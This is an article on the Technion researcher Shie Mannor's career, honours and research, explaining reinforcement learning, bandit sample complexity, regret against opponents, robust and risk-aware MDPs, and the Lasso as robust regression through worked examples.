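# Shie Mannor: career and research on decisions under uncertainty

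## Mannor's posts and honours, and the basic ideas of the field

Shie Mannor is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology, in Haifa. His main field is reinforcement learning (RL), the part of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, rather than from a list of correct answers. Much of his research concerns how such a program should act when there is too little data to establish how its surroundings work.

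Mannor says on his website that he wants to understand "how to act and make decisions in dynamic, complex and uncertain environments". Much of his work is theory, but he also has a long and rather odd list of applications. The list, on his Technion research group's page *Shie Mannor*, includes only applications that reached at least a semi-commercial prototype or that he plans to take that far. Among them are power management for laptops, a learning agent for a combat-aircraft simulator, compression of large databases, and software that works out from a phone what its owner is doing. Separately, he studies electricity grids, where he tries to understand from data how a grid behaves before he proposes a way to control it.

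### Career and present posts

Mannor earned a BSc in electrical engineering and a BA in mathematics from the Technion in 1996, both summa cum laude. He then served for almost four years as an intelligence officer in the Israel Defense Forces and afterwards worked on a few high-tech ventures. In 2002 he completed a PhD in electrical engineering at the Technion under Nahum Shimkin, with a thesis on learning against opponents. He spent the next two years as a Fulbright postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS), where he worked with John Tsitsiklis.

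Mannor joined the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at McGill University in Montreal in July 2004 and stayed until August 2010. From 2005 to 2009 he held a Canada Research Chair in Machine Learning there, a professorship that the Canadian government funds. He also dates his Technion post from 2008, and he doesn't explain the overlap of about two years. Two of the doctoral students on his Technion group's page started in March 2009, which suggests that he was already supervising in Haifa well before he left McGill.

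Ten years after his return, Mannor became head of a joint Center for Artificial Intelligence, which the Technion and the chip maker Intel opened on 8 October 2018. Shimkin, his old supervisor, attended the opening as dean of electrical engineering. Mannor said in the Technion's announcement that Intel would support projects that Technion faculty carried out with Intel researchers, in areas such as natural language processing, deep learning and the tuning of hardware to learning algorithms. He counted about 20 faculty members whose main field was machine learning, and another 40 in related fields.

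By 2019 his title had changed to head of the Center for Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems, which had Intel as a partner, according to *Center Stage*, part of the Technion president's report for that year. This was probably the same centre under a wider name, since the report describes it as newly inaugurated and repeats remarks from the Intel opening. Its remit included personalised cancer treatment, farming, finance and autonomous vehicles. "Now we can work with much larger companies with complex needs," Mannor said. At the time he was an associate editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *Operations Research* and *Mathematics of Operations Research*.

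By March 2022 he co-led the centre with Assaf Schuster, a Technion computer scientist, and the two led a conference on moving AI "from hype to productivity". Mannor's lecture there covered what RL could not yet do, as the American Technion Society's *What's Next in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports. RL had mastered chess and Go, but it had not solved self-driving or even traffic jams at big roundabouts because, he said, some things are very hard for a computer to identify. He gave the example of a plastic bag blowing across the road, which a human driver knows is no reason to swerve but a computer did not.

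As of August 2026, Mannor's main post was still his professorship in electrical and computer engineering. He has also been a courtesy member of the Technion's Data and Decision Sciences faculty since 2021, according to his Technion staff profile, *Mannor, Shie*. He co-directs Tech.AI, the Technion's centre for artificial intelligence, with Schuster, the computational biologist Shai Shen-Orr and the machine-learning researcher Tamir Hazan. Outside the university, he is a Distinguished Scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA and chief scientist and co-founder of Jether Energy Research, according to the author note in a 2026 textbook, Mannor, Mansour and Tamar's *Reinforcement Learning Foundations*. He has more than 330 papers, according to the same note. NVIDIA's *Shie Mannor*, a list of his work with the company's researchers, runs to 2025 and includes papers on video compression and text-to-image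 generation.

### Honours

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in his field, elected Mannor a Fellow in its class of 2022. The Technion's *Congratulating Prof. Mannor for the distinguished recognition* (2021) gives the citation as "for contributions to reinforcement learning and decision-making under uncertainty".

His best-documented research prize came three years earlier. On 29 January 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave the Outstanding Paper Award of its annual conference to *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, which it credits to Yonathan Efroni, Gal Dalal, Bruno Scherrer and Mannor. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that the conference received a record 7,745 submissions. The paper ranked first among the 1,150 accepted, according to Dalal's NVIDIA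 staff profile (*Gal Dalal*).

Later in 2019 Mannor shared a smaller prize with Efroni and Lior Shani, both doctoral students in his group. Their paper was one of three winners listed in *Best Paper Awards* (2019) by OptRL 2019, a workshop on optimisation in RL. It analysed how fast a popular family of RL methods converges. These methods improve a policy in small, restrained steps.

### The textbook

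Mannor has also written a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: Foundations*, with Yishay Mansour of Tel Aviv University and Mannor's former doctoral student Aviv Tamar of the Technion. It grew out of an advanced undergraduate course that they taught at the two universities. Mannor, Mansour and Tamar (2022) put a draft online and were still revising it in November 2024. Cambridge University Press (2026) announced a 350-page edition for the end of July 2026. In June, a German bookseller still gave 31 July as an approximate date, but whether the book came out on schedule is unconfirmed.

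The book sits between introductory texts and the research literature, and it includes full proofs of its results. Mannor and colleagues divide it into planning and learning. In the planning chapters, the decision-maker knows how the world works and only has to compute the best course of action. These chapters begin with problems that involve no chance, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and then add randomness. In the learning chapters, the decision-maker no longer knows how the world works. This order also suits newcomers, because most learning methods are planning methods in which some of the numbers are unknown.

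### Planning: a driver who knows the odds

Suppose a driver has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. The hill road always takes 25 minutes. On the coast road, the driver reaches a junction after 10 minutes and can see the traffic ahead. Four days out of five the way is clear, and the rest of the trip takes 10 minutes. One day in five there is a jam, and the driver can either sit in it for 40 minutes or turn off into a side lane and arrive in 25.

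This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions that consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The states are the depot, the junction with a clear road, the junction with a jam, and the customer's door. The actions are the roads available at each point. The rewards are negative driving times in minutes, so more reward means less driving. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on the route the driver took to get there.

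A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward that it is expected to collect from a given state. Three policies are worth comparing from the depot:

- Take the hill road: −25.
- Take the coast road and sit out any jam: −10 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −26.
- Take the coast road and use the side lane if there is a jam: −10 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−25) = −23.

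The coast road is the best choice, but only for a driver who will handle the jam well. Someone who assumed that a jam means waiting would compare 26 minutes with 25 and head for the hills. The first turn has no fixed worth until the later turns are settled, and so the calculation has to run backwards: find the best action at the junction, then use the result to choose at the depot. This is dynamic programming, and one equation captures it:

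$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best value obtainable from state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. A half-hour trip needs no discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1. In a problem that goes on forever, a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the total reward finite.

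Most MDPs have loops, so there is no last junction to start from. Value iteration instead starts with any guess for $V$, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less, so the guesses converge to the true values. Mathematicians call such a procedure a contraction.

The paper that won the AAAI prize is about whether this guarantee still holds under a common shortcut. Programs for games such as chess and Go search a tree of possible moves several steps deep, and rely on estimated values only where the tree stops. These programs usually chose the move by search, but ignored the total reward found in the search when updating the value estimates. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019) proved that this procedure is not a contraction in general, so repeated updates may never settle. They proposed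 using the return along the best path in the tree to update the values of the states just below the starting point, which takes almost no extra computation because the search already produces that return. The error then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^h$ per round, where $h$ is the depth of the tree. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a search five steps deep, each round cuts the error to 59% of what it was, against 90% for ordinary value iteration. They also derived convergence rates for two versions of the method in which both the search and the value estimates contain noise.

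### Learning: a driver who does not

A new driver doesn't know how often the coast road jams. In model-based learning, the driver keeps a log, estimates the chance of a jam from it, and then plans as before, using the estimate in place of the true figure. A model-free learner works without estimating the chance of a jam. It keeps a running score for each action in each state and, after every trip, moves the score a little towards the latest result.

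Either method works for four states. A real city has thousands of junctions, in all kinds of traffic and weather, and so has far too many states for a table of scores. The learner then needs function approximation, which uses a formula, often a neural network, to estimate a state's value from its features, even if the learner has never visited that state. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward.

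Mohri explains in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* that an RL learner's own actions determine which data it gets, whereas in ordinary machine learning a program studies examples that somebody has already labelled. For example, a driver who never takes the coast road learns nothing about it. Rewards can also arrive late, which makes it hard to tell which decisions led to them. Mannor was still working on that difficulty in 2025, when he and four co-authors published a paper on learners that receive one reward for a whole series of steps. The Technion's *Shie Mannor* research page lists the paper among his recent work.

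Having to gather one's own data creates a conflict between exploration, which means trying things to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using what already seems best. The simplest problem with this conflict is the multi-armed bandit, a choice among several options whose average rewards are unknown and can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In the driver's case, this means ignoring the junction and picking a road each morning. The driver then learns how long that road took, but not how long the other would have taken.

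Researchers score a bandit learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it collected than the best fixed choice in hindsight would have given. Suppose the coast road averages 23 minutes and the hill road 25, and the driver takes the hill road on 30 of 100 mornings. The expected regret is 30 × 2 = 60 minutes. Some regret is unavoidable, since a driver who never tests the second road may always take the worse one. The aim is a learner whose regret grows more and more slowly over time. The last chapter of the textbook covers regret minimisation, and another of Mannor's 2025 papers, *On Bits and Bandits*, measures how much a given amount of information can reduce regret.

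In a bandit problem, the effect of ignorance is easy to see because the driver loses minutes every morning. In a full MDP, a plan that looks optimal can hide that loss. A planner that treats its estimates as exact will favour actions whose value it has overestimated, so errors in the model do not simply average out. If a few lucky trips lead the driver to put the chance of a jam at one in five when it is really one in two, the policy that looks best will take 27.5 minutes on average instead of the predicted 23, and the hill road would have been quicker.

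## Doctorate and MIT: learning against opponents and from limited data

The driver's traffic is random, but the odds stay the same from day to day, so extra trips tend to improve the estimate. Mannor's doctoral thesis under Shimkin, *Reinforcement Learning in Competitive Environments*, did not assume fixed odds. It dealt with settings where a learner's results also depend on other players, who may change their behaviour at any time and for any reason. At MIT, Mannor returned to fixed odds and studied how much data a learner needs and how far to trust a value computed from it.

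### Regret against an opponent

Suppose that two players each show a coin. The learner wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Showing heads or tails at random guarantees an average of zero, whatever the opponent does. But the opponent may be playing badly. If the opponent shows heads in 70 rounds out of 100, a learner who showed heads every time would win 40 points, or 0.4 per round. The learner's regret is measured against that figure. Averaged over $n$ rounds, it is

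$$\max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r(i,j_k)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r(i_k,j_k)$$

where $i_k$ and $j_k$ are the learner's and the opponent's actions in round $k$, and $r$ is the learner's reward. The first term is the score of the best single action against everything the opponent did.

The statistician James Hannan proved in 1957 that a learner can drive this gap to zero, at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, without knowing anything about the opponent's plans. In his method, the learner plays the best response to the opponent's record so far, with some random noise added. Without the noise, an opponent who knew the method could predict every move.

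In Hannan's setting, each round starts afresh. A stochastic game is an MDP with a second player, in which both players' actions can affect the rewards and the next state. This makes it much harder to determine how well the learner could have done in hindsight. In the coin game, anyone can replay the opponent's 100 choices against a different choice by the learner and compute the score. In a stochastic game, a different choice might have led to different states, and the record covers only the states the players visited.

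Mannor and Shimkin took on this problem in a 2003 paper, *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes*. They assumed, roughly, that play can always return to some fixed state, so no mistake is permanent. Their target was the best average reward the learner could get against an opponent who always chose actions in each state with the frequencies observed in the real opponent's play. This target is the "empirical Bayes envelope" of the title, and no learner can guarantee reaching it in every game.

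*Regret Minimization in Repeated Matrix Games with Variable Stage Duration* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2007) uses a simpler game to show what goes wrong. The learner chooses between a quick action and a slow one, and tries to earn as many points per minute as possible.

| Learner's action | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Quick (1 minute) | 0 points | 5 points |
| Slow (3 minutes) | 1 point | 0 points |

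The opponent plays left for $N$ rounds and then right for $N$ rounds. At the halfway point, the slow action looks best in hindsight because it earns a third of a point per minute, while the quick one earns nothing. A learner with no regret at that point must have played slow almost throughout, which takes about $3N$ minutes. After the switch, the learner's best choice is to play quick, which adds $5N$ points in $N$ minutes. The total is $6N$ points in $4N$ minutes, or 1.5 per minute. Always playing quick would have earned $5N$ points in $2N$ minutes, or 2.5 per minute.

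A learner who bets on the quick action from the start has regret at the halfway point instead. The opponent can repeat this strategy over longer and longer blocks, so the regret never dies away. Knowing the opponent's schedule in advance doesn't help, because the learner cannot get back the time already spent. The same problem arises in stochastic games, because a three-minute action is equivalent to a detour through extra states before play returns to the starting point.

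The learner can reach the full target if only the opponent's actions affect the state. The learner's choices then affect only the rewards, and the problem becomes much more like Hannan's. For other cases, Mannor and Shimkin proved that a learner can always reach a lower target, the convex Bayes envelope. Their proof uses David Blackwell's approachability theory from the 1950s, which covers games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. According to Blackwell's theorem, a player can steer the running average of those lists into a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, if they have a suitable reply to every mix of actions by the opponent. In this problem, the list contains the learner's average reward and the observed frequencies, and the set contains every combination in which the reward meets the target. The set has a dent wherever the target bulges upwards, so Mannor and Shimkin lowered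 the target just enough to remove the dents.

The lower target is still useful because it never falls below what the learner could secure against the worst possible opponent. In games where play can move between all the states, it is strictly higher whenever the opponent's frequencies differ from worst-case play. In the quick-and-slow game, the learner can secure about 0.31 points per minute against any opponent. Against one who plays left and right equally often, the 2007 version of the lower target is about 1.37, and the full target is 2.5.

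Whether the learner has anything to regret depends on what counts as hindsight. In the quick-and-slow game, the opponent switches after a given number of rounds, however long they take. If the switch came at a fixed time instead, after $3N$ minutes, always playing quick would have earned $5N$ points in $4N$ minutes, or 1.25 per minute, and the learner, who earned 1.5 per minute, would have nothing to regret. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin used a setting of this second kind in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, with fixed transition probabilities and rewards that vary arbitrarily over time. They proved that a learner can do as well as any fixed policy would have done in hindsight.

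Learning is still very hard when an opponent controls the transitions. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) studied a learner who plays many episodes of $H$ steps, chooses among $A$ actions at each step, and sees only the path taken. If an opponent can change every transition, the regret must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{A^H}$. With two actions and 20 steps, that factor is about 1,000. But if the opponent can interfere at only two known, consecutive steps, their method reduces the corresponding factor to $\sqrt{8}$, or less than 3. Results like the first have led other researchers, much like Mannor and Shimkin, to settle for a weaker target, such as the score the learner could secure against a worst-case opponent.

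Regret itself is also open to objection, because it holds the opponent's actions fixed while varying the learner's, and a real opponent might have reacted to the change. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore consider ordinary regret inadequate against opponents who adapt. They compare the learner's return with what it would have been if the learner had followed a different policy and the opponent had responded to it.

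### How many trials a good choice takes

Mannor's best-known question from MIT is how many trials a learner needs to find a good option in a multi-armed bandit. The learner tries $n$ options for a while and must then commit to one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen option's average reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Rewards earned during the trials don't count, so regret is no longer the measure.

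Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that in the worst case the expected number must grow at least as fast as

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

however cleverly the learner chooses what to try next. For 10 options, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, $n/\varepsilon^2$ is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, which gives about 3,000 trials. This is a scale and not a proved minimum. The constant in the proof is only about 1/400, and the proof covers failure probabilities below about 0.5%. The formula is more useful for showing how costs change. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 quadruples the figure to 12,000, while cutting the chance of failure tenfold, to 0.5%, raises it only to about 5,300.

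Coin tosses explain each factor. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives about 50 heads, give or take 5, and a coin with a 60% chance of heads gives about 60. So it takes around 100 tosses, which is $1/\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, before the two begin to look different. Further tosses make a misleading run of luck exponentially less likely, so each tenfold cut in the chance of failure requires the same number of extra tosses, which accounts for the logarithm. The factor $n$ arises because any of the $n$ coins might be the good one, and tossing one gives no information about the others.

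To turn this into a proof, Mannor and Tsitsiklis compared possible worlds. In the first, coin 0 is slightly better than fair and all the others are fair, so the learner should choose coin 0. The second differs only in that one other coin, say coin 7, is better still. A learner that rarely tosses coin 7 gets nearly the same record in both worlds, so it will often choose coin 0 in both. They quantified this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a given record is in one world than in the other. If the learner in the first world tosses coin 7 fewer times, on average, than a certain multiple of $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$, the chance of wrongly choosing coin 0 in the second world exceeds $\delta$. The same argument applies to each of the other coins, which gives the bound its factor of $n$.

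Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2002) had already shown, in *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes*, that a learner could match this rate. Their method, median elimination, needs only a constant multiple of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ trials. In each round, the learner tries every remaining option a set number of times and discards the half that did worse. In later rounds, when few options remain, it can try each one more times. Trying all the options equally often and picking the winner has a larger logarithm, $\log(n/\delta)$, in its standard guarantee, because the guarantee has to allow for a misleading result from any of the $n$ options. The 2002 paper also had a lower bound, but only for $\delta$ above $1/n$, so it didn't cover a learner who wants high confidence. The 2004 proof covers that case. Together, the two papers establish how many trials are needed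 in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

Easier cases need fewer trials. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also derived a bound for specific sets of coins, in which a clearly inferior coin contributes roughly one over the square of its distance from the best. A coin 0.3 below the best contributes about 11 units, compared with 100 for a coin 0.1 below. If the learner knows the list of biases but not which coin has which, the product becomes a sum, $(1/\varepsilon^2)(n+\log(1/\delta))$. In the example, this is about 1,300 instead of 3,000, again up to a constant.

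The bandit result also applies to full MDPs. Even-Dar and colleagues ran a simulated form of value iteration and used their bandit method to choose among the actions in each pass, which reduced how much a large number of actions slowed learning. The paper was an early collaboration between Mannor and Mansour, who later co-wrote the textbook with him.

### When an estimated model misstates the value

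The third project began with data someone else had already collected. Mannor and Tsitsiklis worked on it with Duncan Simester of MIT's business school and Peng Sun of Duke University. They asked how wrong a planner's calculation of a policy's value can be when it uses estimated probabilities.

Take a customer who brings in a reward of 1 per period and stays for another period with probability $p$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the customer's value is

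$$V=1+0.9\,p\,V=\frac{1}{1-0.9\,p}$$

If $p$ is really 0.9, the value is 5.26. Suppose the data are equally likely to give an estimate of 0.8 or 1.0. These estimates are right on average, but they give values of 3.57 and 10, which average 6.79. The overestimate causes a larger error than the underestimate because $p$ enters again in every later period, so the value rises faster as $p$ increases. The average error in the value, here 1.52, is the bias, and the spread between one estimate and the next is the variance.

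This example exaggerates the bias because the errors in $p$ are so large. With estimates of 0.89 and 0.91, the values are 5.03 and 5.52, and the bias is only about 0.01. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, falls by a much smaller factor, from 3.2 to 0.25. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) proved that, in general, for a fixed policy, the bias shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, and the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root. With a reasonable amount of data, variance is therefore the bigger problem.

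They tested this on the records of a mail-order company that sold women's clothing. The data covered about 1.72 million customers and 133 mailings over six years. For each mailing, the company chose who would get a catalogue, at a cost of about 65 cents each. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how many items they had bought and the average price. They then split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, and estimated the value of the company's existing policy separately from each part. The full data gave $28.54, which they treated as the true value. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, a bias of 11 cents that was not statistically significant. But their standard deviation was 97 cents, and 95% of them fell between $26.59 and $30.49. The company would normally have only one such estimate.

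In the conference version, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), Mannor, Simester and colleagues reported a relative error of 6.4% with 0.66 million transactions per segment and 2.9% with 16.26 million. About 25 times as much data cut the error by only a little more than half, which is less than one might expect.

The paper's practical contribution is a set of formulas that estimate the bias and variance from a single data set. In the catalogue data, the true value fell within one estimated standard deviation about 69% of the time and within two about 96% of the time, close to the 68% and 95% expected under a normal distribution. The formulas did somewhat worse with discount factors very close to 1, where errors build up over many more periods.

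All of this applies to a policy fixed in advance. Bias becomes a real problem when the planner uses the same data to choose the policy. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1. The higher estimate will average about 56 cents, so the planner expects a gain that doesn't exist. Even with about 1.6 million observations, 1% of the catalogue data, the estimated value of the optimised mailing policy was too high by an average of about 6.3% of the best achievable value, $33.59. The researchers corrected the estimate by evaluating the chosen policy on separate data. This removes the upward bias, but the policy itself may still be the wrong one. Mannor and his colleagues had no solution to that problem and doubted that a general one existed.

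Robust planning, which Mannor took up later, can be seen as a response to it, because the planner looks for a policy that still does well under the worst plausible model. That link is an interpretation, since the 2007 paper doesn't propose planning for the worst case. Its closing remarks do come close, though. There the authors say that standard algorithms don't account for the variance of their value estimates when they improve a policy, and suggest that doing so might produce better policies.

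## McGill and the return to Haifa: planning when the model may be wrong

At MIT, Mannor had measured how far an estimated model could mislead a planner. At McGill, and later in Haifa, he and his students looked for policies that still perform well when the model is wrong. They built on the robust MDP. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, had published its founding papers in 2005.

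### The worst plausible model

An ordinary planner uses the nominal model, which is the best single estimate of an MDP's probabilities and rewards. A robust planner starts from an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, the collection of models that it regards as possible, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U}\;V^{\pi}_{P}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{P}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if $P$ is the true model.

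Suppose the delivery driver knows only that the chance of a jam on the coast road, $p$, is between 20% and 50%. With the side lane as a way out, the coast road takes $20+15p$ minutes on average, which is 27.5 at worst. The hill road always takes 25, so a robust driver takes the hill road. This decision depends on the uncertainty set, which here is the range of possible values for $p$. If better records lowered the upper limit to 30%, the coast road's worst-case average would be 24.5 minutes and the driver would switch to it.

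Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks the model that hurts the decision-maker most. The game is easy to solve if nature's choice in one state and action puts no limit on its choices elsewhere, a property called rectangularity. Dynamic programming then needs only one extra step, which is to find the worst probabilities for each action before choosing the best action:

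$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Without some independence of this kind, the problem is NP-hard in general. This means no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### A value reached with a chosen probability

An uncertainty set has a hard edge, since it treats each model as either possible or impossible. Erick Delage, then at Stanford, and Mannor worked with a probability distribution over models instead. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), they looked for the highest value $y$ that some policy reaches with a chosen probability:

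$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(V^{\pi}\ge y\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the planner wants a figure that the policy's true value will fall below only one time in 20. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the planner more pessimistic.

The problem is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain and they are normally distributed. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, and its 5th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. A policy with a mean value of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 achieves at least about 21.8 with 95% probability. One with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1 achieves at least about 25.4, so the planner should prefer it. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 50%, standard convex optimization software can find the best policy.

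Other kinds of uncertainty about the rewards can make the problem NP-hard, and so can uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Errors in the transition probabilities are hard to handle because they compound, as in the example of the returning customer. Later researchers often settle for a safe approximation, such as the one in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019). They build an uncertainty set that contains the true model with, say, 95% confidence and solve the robust MDP for that set. The resulting guarantee holds with at least that confidence but may be lower than the best available.

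Huan Xu, who finished a doctorate under Mannor at McGill in 2009, worked with him on a compromise between sets and full distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010), the planner states several nested sets, each with its own confidence level. Suppose the driver is 90% sure that the chance of a jam is at most 30%, and certain that it is at most 50%. The worst distribution that fits those beliefs puts 90% of its weight on 30% and the rest on 50%, for an average of 32%. The coast road then takes 24.8 minutes, slightly less than the hill road.

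### Errors in a table of data

With Constantine Caramanis of the University of Texas at Austin, Xu and Mannor also found worst-case reasoning in the Lasso, a standard statistical method that nobody had designed that way. In linear regression, the analyst has a table $A$, with one column per feature, and wants weights $x$ that make $Ax$ close to the observed results $b$. Small errors in the table can change the weights a great deal. The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, reduces this sensitivity by penalising large weights, and sets many weights to exactly zero.

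Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, supposed that an adversary could add an error $\delta_i$ to each column, with length at most $c_i$. They proved that

$$\min_x\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le c_i}\;\big\|b-(A+\Delta)x\big\|_2\;=\;\min_x\;\Big\{\|b-Ax\|_2+\sum_i c_i\,|x_i|\Big\}$$

where $\Delta$ is the table of errors. The left side is robust regression, and the right side is the Lasso when all the $c_i$ are equal.

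The proof is short. The weight $x_i$ multiplies the error in column $i$, so that error can lengthen the vector of prediction errors by at most $c_i|x_i|$. The adversary can reach this limit in every column at once by pointing each $\delta_i$ along the existing prediction error, with the sign that lengthens it. If the prediction error has length 3, the weights are 2 and −1, and each column can be off by 0.5, the worst case is $3+1+0.5=4.5$. The formula uses the length of the error and the usual Lasso uses its square, but the two give the same solutions once the size of the penalty is adjusted.

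This interpretation lets an analyst who knows how noisy each measurement is set $c_i$ accordingly, instead of tuning it. It also helps explain why some weights are zero, because a feature keeps its weight only if it remains useful under every allowed error. But Xu and colleagues also proved that a method that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable, where stable means that changing one training example barely changes the predictions. The Lasso's predictions can therefore change sharply when one training example does, even though it guards against bounded errors in the feature columns.

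El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret had already linked a limit on the total error in the table to a different penalty. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents the two results side by side. The Lasso version now appears as a theorem in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

### Lightning does not strike twice

Robust planning has a reputation for being too cautious. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which normally costs 1 but could cost 5, and a contractor offers to do the whole job for 25. A robust planner with an independent uncertainty set for each step must allow for all ten steps costing 5, a total of 50, so it hires the contractor. But the job would normally cost 10, and all ten steps going wrong may be very unlikely.

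In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu limited how many states can depart from the nominal model. If at most two of the ten steps can go wrong, the worst case is $8\times1+2\times5=18$, and the planner keeps the job. The planner would change the decision only if four steps could go wrong, which would raise the worst case to 26.

They also gave a rule for choosing the limit when states go wrong independently. If each of the ten steps has a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives a limit of about 3.5 at 95% confidence, so the planner should allow for three failures. The formula is conservative, since an exact calculation for this example shows that two or fewer failures occur about 99% of the time.

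The problem's difficulty depends on when nature chooses the faulty states. In one version, nature chooses them in advance and the decision-maker never learns which they are. This version is NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set is a line segment between two models. It can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem) if the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain.

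In the other version, the model departs from normal over time, and the decision-maker sees each departure after acting, as a helicopter pilot notices a storm or an investor notices a crash. The limit applies to the number of time steps with a departure. The planner can solve this version by working backwards, as in an ordinary MDP, if the state includes the number of departures still allowed, $d$. At each step, either the model stays normal and $d$ is unchanged, or the model departs in the worst possible way and $d$ falls by one.

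Mannor and colleagues tested the second version on a simulated shop over 100 days. The shop could hold 20 items, each bought for 5 and sold for 50. About 10 customers came on a normal day, and 20 came at once on a rush day. Holding stock and turning customers away both cost money. They computed policies for different limits on the number of rushes, from zero to one every day, and ran each policy 100,000 times at each of three rush probabilities. A well-chosen limit, such as the expected number of rushes, did about as well as an optimal policy computed with the true probability. Ignoring rushes or preparing for one every day did worse.

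The test favored the method because the simulated rushes occurred independently and the best limits were close to the true average number of rushes. In practice, one cause can make many states depart from the nominal model at once. A recession affects every customer segment, and a faulty sensor corrupts every reading. A planner who allowed for two departures would then have very little protection.

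### Risk when the model is right

Even a planner with a perfect model can have bad luck. A steady income and a gamble with the same average are equally good when measured by expected reward, but many people would not consider them equally good.

A natural remedy is to ask for a high average and a low variance, as investors do. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) showed that this causes problems when decisions are made in sequence. In one of their examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the second step the decision-maker can choose 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5. If the variance has to be zero, however, the decision-maker must choose 0 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1. In longer problems, someone who is lucky early may deliberately seek losses to keep the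 total near its average.

They also proved that finding a policy that meets given targets for mean and variance is NP-hard. The proof starts with a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8. A coin toss either ends the process with a total of zero or sends it through one state per number, where the decision-maker chooses to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, as in $3+5-8$. Finding a zero-variance policy is therefore as hard as splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, a known NP-hard problem. But for whole-number rewards, Mannor and Tsitsiklis found methods whose running time grows with the size of the rewards, which is manageable if the rewards are small.

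Mannor's student Aviv Tamar wrote his doctoral thesis, *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, between 2011 and 2015. Part of this work used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Mannor developed a policy gradient method that uses sampled outcomes to improve a policy's CVaR, though it may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

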